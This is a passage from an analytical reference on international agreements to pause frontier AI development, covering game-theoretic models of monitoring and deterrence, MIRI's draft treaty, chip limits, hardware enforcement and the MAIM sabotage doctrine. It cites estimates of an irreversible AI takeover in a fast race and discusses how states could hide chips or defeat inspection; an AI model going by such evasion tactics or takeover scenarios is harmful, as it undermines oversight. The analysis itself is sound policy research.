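If the violation is detected in time, the other country restarts its own programme and both get the race payoff of 1.0. Otherwise the breakout goes unanswered. With these payoffs, the earlier condition for compliance requires at least a 0.7/2.2 chance of timely detection, or about 32 percent, so mw must be at least ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383.

At the start of the pause the follower's window is 12 months, so m has to be at least 0.383/12, or about 0.032 findings a month. Monitors this weak would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, but they still deter because a violator who is caught in time loses 1.5 compared with cooperating, while one who succeeds gains only 0.7.

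Both countries must also consent to the monitoring. In the example, it reduces each country's payoff by 27m, and refusing the agreement leaves them with the race payoff of 1.0. They consent only if 2.5 − 27m is at least 1.0, so m can't exceed 0.056. At the start, the monitoring needed for deterrence reduces each country's payoff by 0.86, to 1.64, which is still better than racing.

Meeting both conditions makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one, because a country that expects the other to race still does best by racing too.

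### Deterrence without much protection

Monitoring that gives a 32 percent chance of timely detection lets 68 percent of attempted breakouts succeed. That doesn't matter if the threat deters every attempt, but it matters a great deal if a government values a breakout more than its rival thought. If a country valued an unanswered breakout at 4.0 instead of 3.2, deterring it would take a 50 percent chance of timely detection. Monitoring with a 32 percent chance would not deter that country and would probably fail to detect its violation in time.

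A country may therefore want to limit the chance that a breakout succeeds, whether or not anyone is likely to attempt one. To keep that chance at or below a tolerated level β, the monitoring has to satisfy

m ≥ ln(1/β)/w.

The table applies this to the 12-month window at the start of the pause.

| Tolerated chance of success | Timely detection needed | Average time to a finding | Cost to each country |
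|---|---|---|---|
| 68% (just enough to deter) | 32% | 31 months | 0.86 |
| 50% | 50% | 17 months | 1.56 |
| 25% | 75% | 8.7 months | 3.12 |
| 10% | 90% | 5.2 months | 5.18 |

Neither country gains more than 1.5 from cooperating, so they would pay only for the monitoring in the first row. Even if they spent the whole 1.5 on monitoring, a breakout would succeed about 51 percent of the time. They could hold that chance to 10 percent only if monitoring cost less than a third of what Gan assumes. At the cost Gan assumes, the two countries can afford enough monitoring to deter a rational violator with known payoffs, but not enough to stop most of the violators who try.

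### Why the window shrinks

Gan takes the length of the first window from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Gan uses a lead of 6 months and a catch-up time of 12 months.

Catching up takes longer than the lead because a follower learns from the country ahead and has less left to copy as the gap closes. It can copy published methods, train on the leader's models or steal from the leader's laboratories. In the calibrated model, this diffusion supplies 81 percent of the follower's progress at first and closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. The follower has to close the last part of the gap with its own research.

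If the follower's own research proceeds at a constant speed, the catch-up time is

ln(1 + u)/δ,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research at the start. A six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up time imply a u of about 3.9 and a δ of about 0.13.

In the full model, research speeds up because both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months. Gan assumes that research capacity grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating a year into the pause has the same gap to close as at the beginning but twice the research capacity, and one that starts after two years has four times as much. Diffusion does not speed up in this way, so the window shrinks by less than half each year.

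| Month of the pause | Follower's window | Cost of enough monitoring to deter | Payoff left from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The shortest window for which both countries will still pay for enough monitoring to deter the follower is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window, and the follower's window shrinks to it at month 18.9. After that, better monitoring could still deter the follower, but it would cost each country more than the agreement is worth. By month 24, both countries would rather race than keep the agreement.

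This is what Gan means by saying agreements have a clock. An observer who compared only the two countries' best models would see the same six-month gap at month 24 as on the first day and might conclude that nothing had changed. A fixed deadline for detection fails for the same reason. If inspectors promised to find any violation within a year, that would be soon enough in the first month. But if the follower started cheating at month 12 and the inspectors found out ten months later, they would have kept their promise after the follower had already overtaken the leader.

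How long cooperation lasts depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and the speed of the response. If a country restarts the moment it learns of a violation, cooperation ends at month 18.9 of the planned 36-month pause. With the same immediate response, halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, when less time remains in the pause than a violator would need, and doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. At the original cost, a one-month delay in responding brings the end forward to month 14.8, and a two-month delay brings it forward to month 10.9. Cooperation would also end at month 10.9 if compute doubled every three months instead of six.

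To extend the agreement without better monitors, Gan proposes requiring both countries to do the same amount of safety research and verifying that they do it. If this lowered the chance of disaster under cooperation from 10 to 6.8 percent, cooperation would be worth 2.6. The countries would be less tempted to cheat and would spend more on monitoring, and the agreement would last until month 25.5. The AI Futures Project's Plan A calls for a five-year pause, which would need much more support than this requirement provides.

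### Rivals that are nearly equal

The 12-month window depends on the follower having to rely on the leader's ideas. If the follower is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and does all its own research, it catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it then takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which is more than the countries will pay for. They would pay for it if monitoring were half the price, so cheaper monitoring can determine whether countries that are nearly equal reach an agreement at all.

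If the countries also have equally capable models, a violator moves ahead on the first day, and the window as defined so far is zero. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would be decisive. Let Δ be the progress that a country at full speed makes in the first Δ months after the date at which both paused. With research capacity doubling every year, the window at month d is

(12/ln 2) × ln[1 + (2^(Δ/12) − 1) × 2^(−d/12)].

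If a 12-month lead is decisive, the response window is 12 months at first, 7.02 months after one year and 3.86 months after two. It shrinks faster than in the main example because no part of it depends on diffusion. Cooperation lasts until month 12.4. If a nine-month lead is decisive, cooperation lasts only until month 5.7, and if a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement never starts.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different model. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, two states choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The model has no monitoring and assumes that a race carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They find that the temptation to cut corners is strongest when the states are close to parity, because a sprint is then most likely to change who wins. But if the states fear a catastrophe enough, pausing becomes the better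 choice for both, even at parity.

The one advantage of equality is that equal countries may find it easier to sign an agreement. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that a state far enough ahead may prefer to race, although the state behind could offer it concessions. In Gan's model, unequal prospects reduce the weaker side's gain from cooperating. If the leader expected 55 percent of control after an open race and the follower 45 percent, the agreement would end at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. The best partners for a pause would have similar prospects in a race but need a long time to overtake each other, and few real rivals are likely to meet both conditions.

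### When a restart is too dangerous to threaten

So far, a timely finding has always led the injured country to restart. It will do so only if racing is better for it than waiting. Gan writes the condition as

(1 − p₂)χZ > (c − d) + (p₂ − p₁)Y.

Here Y is the value of survival, Z is the value of control, and χ is the country's share of control in a race. Developing costs c and pausing costs d. The chance of disaster is p₁ if one country advances and p₂ if both do. The left side is the control the country can expect to recover by racing. The right side is the extra cost of development plus the extra risk to its survival. With the baseline figures, the left side is 1.2 and the right side is 0.8, so the threat is credible.

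The injured country's threat to restart would stop being credible if an open race became much more dangerous. With the other figures unchanged, the country restarts only if the chance of disaster in a race is below about 53 percent. Above that, it does better by letting the violator win. The violator can work this out in advance, so no amount of monitoring deters it, because the injured country would not respond even if it detected the violation in time.

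The AI Futures Project's own estimates fall on the wrong side of that threshold. In its worked example, going at full speed from automated coding to AI that surpasses the best human experts takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. On these assumptions, Gan's simulation gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 2.3 percent if they complete a 36-month pause. When the game uses those risks, the leader would not respond to a breakout at the start. The threat to respond becomes credible after 6.1 months, because safety research slowly makes a race more survivable. The agreement then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4, which leaves open how the countries would get through the first six months.

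A much safer race doesn't solve the problem. If full-speed development carried a 25 percent risk, the injured country would restart from the first day, but cooperation would avert less danger, so both countries would be willing to pay less for monitoring. At the baseline price, the agreement would last only until month 0.1.

Aarne and Petrie reach a more hopeful result about dangerous races. In their model, a violation always leads to a race once the other side finds it. Cooperation is worth 1, winning the race 1.5, and losing it or suffering a disaster 0. With a 10 percent chance of disaster, a state gains by cheating only if it expects to win at least 74 percent of the time. Their inequality also implies that a one-in-three chance of disaster would deter even a state that was certain to win. Danger can only strengthen deterrence in this model, because the injured state restarts automatically.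 In Gan's model, the injured state chooses whether to respond, and the danger that frightens the violator may also frighten the injured state out of responding. A timely response can therefore suffer from the same commitment problem that weakens late punishment.

Aarne and Petrie's threshold also depends on the size of the prize. If winning is worth 2, a state needs only a 56 percent chance of victory for cheating to be worthwhile.

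### The assumptions that matter most

The month in which Gan's agreement ends depends on the inputs chosen, and several of them could move it by a year or more.

- Overtaking the leader's paused model counts as success. In the calibrated model, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats from the start still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6. If only arriving first mattered, the follower's breakout would not be decisive.
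- An unanswered breakout brings full control. If it brought 78 percent, it would be worth about 2.5, the same as cooperation, and neither country would be tempted. Roussel and colleagues likewise find more room for a pause when winning brings less of an advantage.
- The leader's own window stays at 12 months. If it shrinks as compute grows, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the agreement ends at month 12.4.
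- The payoffs stay the same throughout the pause. The AI Futures Project warns that compute held back from AI development is "dry tinder" for a very fast takeoff if an agreement breaks down, and Aarne and Petrie make the same point about agreements that only verify restraint. A more dangerous race would make both countries willing to pay more for monitoring, but could also make their threat to restart less credible.
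- The follower cheats with its normal programme. A hidden one would probably have fewer chips. With a quarter of the compute, the follower's own research would run at half speed, and the constant-speed formula gives a catch-up time of about 16 months instead of 12.
- Monitors report only true findings, publicly, and at a constant price. A false alarm could start the race that the agreement was meant to avoid.

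The size of a hidden programme is hard to estimate from public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed about 1.1 million to China. It located the facilities for only 15 percent of all the chips, but it used public sources and looked only for large sites. Governments with inspectors and intelligence agencies should do better. But if they miss small sites more often than large ones, a violator can lower its monthly chance of detection by working more slowly at small sites, which gives others a longer window to respond. Gan's model treats the chance of detection and the length of the window as independent.

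### Adding a later penalty

Gan's game ends with an unanswered breakout, so nobody can punish the violator afterwards. The extension that follows is this reference's own and not part of Gan's model. Let L be the later penalty that a violator expects if its breakout succeeds. L already allows for delay and for the chance that nobody punishes, so it corresponds to the product qdL in the earlier condition for late punishment. An unanswered breakout is now worth 3.2 − L, and the chance of timely detection needed to deter it becomes

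(0.7 − L)/(2.2 − L).

The critical window is ln[(2.2 − L)/1.5] divided by 0.0556. The table assumes both countries expect the same penalty and keeps everything else at Gan's baseline.

| Expected later penalty (L) | Timely detection needed | Critical window | Cooperation lasts until | Chance that an attempted breakout succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 32% | 6.89 months | month 18.9 | 68% |
| 0.2 | 25% | 5.2 months | about month 27 | 75% |
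| 0.4 | 17% | 3.3 months | month 31.8 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 6% | 1.2 months | month 31.8 | 94% |
| 0.7 | None | None | month 31.8 | Up to 100% |

If the later penalty L is at least 0.4, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. After that, the game no longer applies because a breakout could not succeed before the scheduled restart. The penalty also helps when the parties are nearly equal. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement could not start without a later penalty, but with L = 0.4 it lasts for almost 12 months.

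These penalties are modest compared with the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating in the game. If the violator sees an 80 percent chance of punishment three years later and discounts the future at 10 percent a year, the actual loss must be about 0.67 to produce an L of 0.4, and about 1.16 to produce an L of 0.7.

Later punishment matters most where the injured country would not dare to restart. A timely finding then does the violator no harm, so the later penalty alone has to offset the 0.7 that the violator gains by succeeding rather than cooperating. A later penalty (L) of 0.4 would be too small to deter in that case, although it nearly halves the detection needed when the threat to restart is credible.

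The last column of the table shows the risk of relying on punishment. If the countries monitor less because L = 0.4, an attempted breakout succeeds 83 percent of the time. They also have no margin for error, because deterring a violator who expects a penalty of 0.2 instead of 0.4 requires a 25 percent chance of timely detection, and their monitoring provides only 17 percent. They would be safer keeping monitoring at its old level and treating the penalty as insurance against misjudging the violator.

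L also probably could not be this large after the kind of breakout Gan describes, because a violator with full control could presumably stop its rival from punishing it. Punishment is more plausible after a less complete victory, which is also less tempting. If a breakout brought 90 percent of control, it would be worth 2.88, and a later penalty of 0.38 would deter it without any timely detection. The injured country would have to be able to impose that penalty with the 10 percent of control it kept.

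## Ways to stop a violation that cannot be answered in time

A country that has lost most of its power to a successful violator is badly placed to punish that violator. Governments that foresee this can try to stop the violation instead, by making it take longer, preparing to respond faster, or using equipment that blocks it without anyone having to respond.

### Making forbidden training take longer

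Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement in November 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared site under international monitoring. The largest cluster allowed without monitoring, running at half its top speed, would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would take two years to reach the 10^24 limit.

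A state that hid more chips would finish much sooner. A researcher at MIRI guesses that the monitors would miss chips with the computing power of 10,000 to 500,000 H100s. The table applies the same arithmetic to these numbers, on the generous assumption that hidden chips work together as efficiently as the sixteen do.

| Hidden chips (H100s or equivalent) | Time to 10^24 operations | Time to 10^26 | Time to 10^27 |
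|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 117 days |
| 500,000 | 34 minutes | 2 days | 23 days |

At the low end of the guess, a state would need more than three years to finish a run of 10^27 operations, which leaves plenty of time to respond. At the high end it would need about three weeks, and few governments could agree on sanctions that quickly. The time needed to finish the run therefore depends mostly on how many chips the monitors miss.

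For this reason the draft gives each country 120 days to gather its larger clusters in declared sites, which inspectors should be able to reach within 12 hours from an international airport. The countries in charge could also cap the yearly production of AI chips so nobody builds a stock for a quick breakout. A country wanting to leave would have to give 12 months' notice, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, four times as long as the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires. During that year it would have to cooperate while the others made sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence.

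Governments could go further and destroy the chips and the factories that make them. A violator might then need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they expect monitoring to be good enough, and because people would lose the use of existing AI models.

Better algorithms weaken all of these measures. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a run that takes 117 days now would take 39 days next year and 13 the year after. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The draft would therefore restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict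 work on faster AI chips and on training a model across many scattered sites.

Limits on chips cannot by themselves enforce a ban on research into AI methods. MIRI cites early research in which about two thirds of recent innovations in these methods had needed less computing power than 16 H100s. Inspectors would have to watch people instead, by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in companies. The MIRI researcher's gut estimate is that progress in algorithms would fall to about a third of its present rate if the top 500 researchers stopped. Even then, the 117-day run would shrink to about 81 days within a year. The estimate assumes that people do the research, which is less true now that AI models speed up the work at companies such as Anthropic. MIRI has not yet precisely defined the research it wants to restrict.

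### Slowing the chips that inspectors can see

Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to slow forbidden training in declared data centres. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to keep exchanging updates to its weights. Running a finished model requires much less communication, because little more than text goes in and out. An operator could arrange the chips in groups of 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Each group could still run a model, but the groups could hardly train one together. Inspectors could use visits and cameras to check the cables and switches without seeing the operator's code.

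In Scher and Thiergart's example, ordinary training of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B would require each group to send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second, compared with about 85 kilobytes a second to run the model. A cheating developer could exchange updates less often and compress them, so Scher and Thiergart assume that the training figure falls by a factor of 10,000, to about 13 megabytes a second. They propose a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which is enough to run the model but would make training about 100 times slower. A four-month training run would then take about 33 years. They give the hundredfold slowdown as an example of a prohibitive delay, and the right limit would change as training methods improve.

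A state could undo the delay by changing the network equipment, which Scher and Thiergart concede would be very easy for a government that had decided to break the agreement. The run would then take four months again, plus the time for rewiring. But the state would first have to expel the inspectors or block their cameras, which would raise the alarm on the first day. In the four-month example near the beginning, an alarm on the first day would have let the same response arrive a month before the run ended instead of a month after.

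The limit on connection speed would be less effective against new training methods. It would hardly delay developers if they came to spend most of their compute on having models write training material rather than on updating weights.

### Agreeing on the response in advance

The rivals in the four-month example could also have saved the treaty by responding faster, and one way to do that is to settle the procedure for responding beforehand.

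The MIRI draft sets short deadlines for this purpose. A country that receives a complaint has 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the agreement's Executive Council orders a short-notice visit to a suspected site, called a challenge inspection, the country has to open the site within 24 hours. When the council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the violator give up chips or call for sanctions. Except in emergencies, the parties would try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before anyone used cyber or military force against the project.

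These deadlines save little time if the council cannot decide. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues require both to agree before any challenge inspection, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. To avoid this, the draft lets any party act alone on credible evidence, with a review by the council afterwards. The other parties promise not to retaliate, but a government whose data centre has just been attacked is unlikely to keep that promise. A written list of measures would also not guarantee that governments kept them in place for long, as the automatic sanctions on India and Pakistan showed.

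The order in which a government tries these measures also has to suit the speed of the violation. If the project takes three years, the government could try sanctions first and see whether they work. If it takes 23 days, the violator would probably finish while the government was still negotiating the sanctions.

### The threat to disable a project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a faster response that needs no treaty. They argue that a state seeking dominance through superintelligence must expect its rivals to disable the project "before it nears completion", which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rivals could start with espionage and covert interference, then move to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, military strikes. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments make these steps known in advance, so that nobody mistakes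 a limited act for the start of a wider war. They also recommend placing data centres far from cities, and allowing inspections so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers deter each other by being able to retaliate. But Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because rivals act before the project succeeds. Like other threats of a timely response, this is easier to believe than a threat of late punishment. However, it works only if rivals detect the project in time, because if they bombed the data centre after the project had finished, copies of the weights would survive elsewhere.

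If monitors make one finding every two months on average and rivals need a month to act on it, the formula from Gan's model gives the rivals a better than 99 percent chance of finding a twelve-month project in time. The chance falls to 92 percent for a six-month project, 63 percent for a three-month project and 39 percent for a two-month project. Rivals have no chance of stopping a one-month project, however ready they are to attack.

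Critics and supporters disagree about which of these cases is realistic. Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as a line that no state should cross. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft agreement, objects that this line is "as late in the game as one could possibly react". Automated research might produce a decisive advantage before anyone could identify it and respond. Rivals would also struggle to tell when a state had crossed the line, because AI takes over research gradually. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, superintelligence comes months to years after automated research. They add that if the time is shorter, inspections could help states enforce earlier limits with a wider margin.

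Abecassis finds the part about inspections circular, because the threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections but is not believable until inspectors can see what the rivals are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja think that espionage can provide the initial information, and that a threat does not need a precise trigger. They observe that rivals have left the American power grid alone even though Washington has never defined which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response. A vague threat may persuade a cautious government to stop earlier, but it does not help anyone find a hidden project sooner.

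Even a timely attack might only slow the project. Developers can return to a saved copy of the model, and in the simulation exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other while both kept advancing. Delaying completion still has some value, but the rivals then have to find and disrupt the project repeatedly.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raise a related doubt. A state has little reason to stop its project if it loses about as much by stopping as it would if rivals disabled the project. Iklé made the same complaint about measures that only restore the balance. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that keeps going has to spend heavily on protecting its project and risks a more severe response. The expense is a deterrent, but the more severe response would work partly as punishment, and the rivals might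 not be willing to carry it out.

The rivals could also attack by mistake. Rehman and colleagues warn of premature strikes based on poor intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja think that any race for superintelligence carries this danger and that agreed steps and inspections would reduce it. That is a fair answer if the states are already racing, but a government that depends on striking early has more reason to act on weak evidence than one that can wait and impose sanctions.

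Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Like Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, he and Oscar Delaney doubted that either side could get far enough ahead to dominate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a small lead into an overwhelming one. Research that fast would make the threat of sabotage necessary, but it would also leave less time to carry it out.

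MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at making advanced AI chips or concentrating them in large data centres. A chip factory takes years to build and is hard to hide, so rivals could respond long before anyone trained a dangerous model. But countries that accepted this limit would give up many of the benefits of advanced AI.

### Chips that enforce the rules

Scher and Thiergart describe a device that would prevent forbidden uses of AI chips. A secure processor next to the chip would control what the chip may do and which other chips it may work with. An enclosure around both would destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. If the device works, a forbidden training run fails without anyone having to establish a violation, meet or attack, so the response time no longer matters.

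Other devices only report violations, such as tamper-evident chips, which have a seal or camera that reveals interference. Scher and Thiergart note that these chips help catch violators but must be paired with enforcement. A state could break the seals, train its model for four months and accept the consequences, so its compliance still depends on a timely response or on fear of retaliation. The MIRI draft also mentions a remote switch that would let the Executive Council turn off chips whose use it could not verify. The switch would work very quickly once the council decided to use it, but China and the United States would again have to agree.

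Nobody has built chips that enforce a treaty and are secure against a determined state. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that developers could design and test one version of the enforcement device in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected robust versions to take another two to five years. All parties would have to trust that nobody had hidden a weakness in the device. A state that keeps the chips in its own buildings could spend years trying to defeat the device, or could make chips without it.

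Even an imperfect device can reduce the late penalty needed to deter a violation. In the first example of late punishment, the violator stood to gain 10, and others had to threaten a penalty of 16.6 to deter it. If the device defeats nine attempts in ten and each failure costs the violator 1, a penalty of about 1.7 is enough. But the violator could first test its method on a few chips. If the method works on them, it will probably work on the rest, and the penalty needed returns to 16.6.

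### What these measures cost

A threat of late punishment costs governments little while everyone complies, but they have to pay for prevention every year, and most of the burden falls on states that comply. Under the MIRI draft, developers would have to show inspectors the code and data for every training run above 10^22 operations, and American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each run in writing.

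Such access can make a country less safe. Daley draws on Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), which explains that the access a state needs to judge whether a rival complies can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a later war. For example, inspectors could use the MIRI draft's register of chips to decide which sites to check, but an enemy could use it to choose targets. Hendrycks and colleagues want data centres to remain vulnerable because that keeps both sides cautious, but a government that expects a war could see this vulnerability as a reason not to sign.

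Daley argues that solving one verification problem can make another worse. If inspectors use better AI tools, they detect more violations but also deduce more secrets from the same records. If the inspected country withholds some of the records, it protects its secrets but leaves doubts that opponents of the agreement in the inspecting country can use to demand more access. The dispute over inspections in the test-ban talks ended in 1963 with a treaty that did not ban underground tests, the ones that would have needed inspectors.

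Daley considers a more modest agreement, in which the United States and China declare their large training runs and let each other monitor them but continue developing AI. This would reduce the risk of a surprise while requiring both countries to give up less. But neither country would take longer to finish a dangerous model, so the warning would help only if the other could respond quickly.

In nuclear arms control, politics has usually been a greater obstacle than technology. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) expects the same for AI and advises against building verification around the worst case. MIRI agrees that political will is mainly what is missing, but thinks that leaders who feared extinction would accept very intrusive checks and would threaten force against countries that refused them. This difference matters for the table of hidden chips, because governments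 that plan for 10,000 hidden chips can manage with fairly ordinary inspections, while those that plan for 500,000 may find that no inspections they could tolerate are enough.

Monitoring also gives power to whoever runs it. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the tracking of chips and researchers. They expect a race to be worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence. This is a good argument for their draft if the only alternative is superintelligence, but a weaker one if the alternative is a milder agreement such as Daley's.

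A fast response brings more false alarms because governments have less time to check the evidence. Suppose that a violation occurs in one year out of fifty, and that monitors detect 90 percent of violations but raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years, which is close to the IAEA's 1983 targets for detection and false alarms. In a thousand years there would be 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three quarters of the alarms would be false. That is tolerable if an alarm leads to an inspection within 24 hours, but not if it leads to an air strike. Late punishment has the advantage that governments can take a year to establish the facts.

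The last drawback is that people would lose the benefits of better AI. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Under the draft, people could keep using those models, and developers could still build specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars. But nobody could train a more capable general model, perhaps for decades.

### When late punishment is cheaper

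Let v be the chance of a violation if governments rely on late punishment, D the harm a successful violation does to them, and k what they lose by punishing it. Prevention costs them K and lowers the chance of a successful violation to u. Late punishment is cheaper when

v(D + k) < K + uD.

In the earlier case, the injured side lost 8 from the violation and another 3 from punishing it. If prevention would lower the chance of a successful violation from 10 percent to 1 percent, it is worth at most about 1.0. If the violation could lead to a disaster with a loss of 200, prevention is worth up to 18.3. The formula assumes that the injured side will still be able to punish the violator, so it understates the case for preventing a violation that might leave the violator in control.

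Late punishment is therefore the better choice for violations that do limited harm and that others can prove afterwards, such as a company registering its chips late or a laboratory training a model slightly above the limit. The government responsible could lose some of its chips or face sanctions a year later, and nobody would need inspectors in every laboratory or a plan to attack a data centre. Late punishment is also the better choice for a larger violation if its advantage would fade within months and the other governments are clearly willing to punish it.

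Governments would have to review that choice regularly, because a breach that is minor now can become serious later. If the number of operations needed to reach a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, then in three years a training run slightly above 10^24 operations will produce a model as capable as one that now takes 27 times as many operations.
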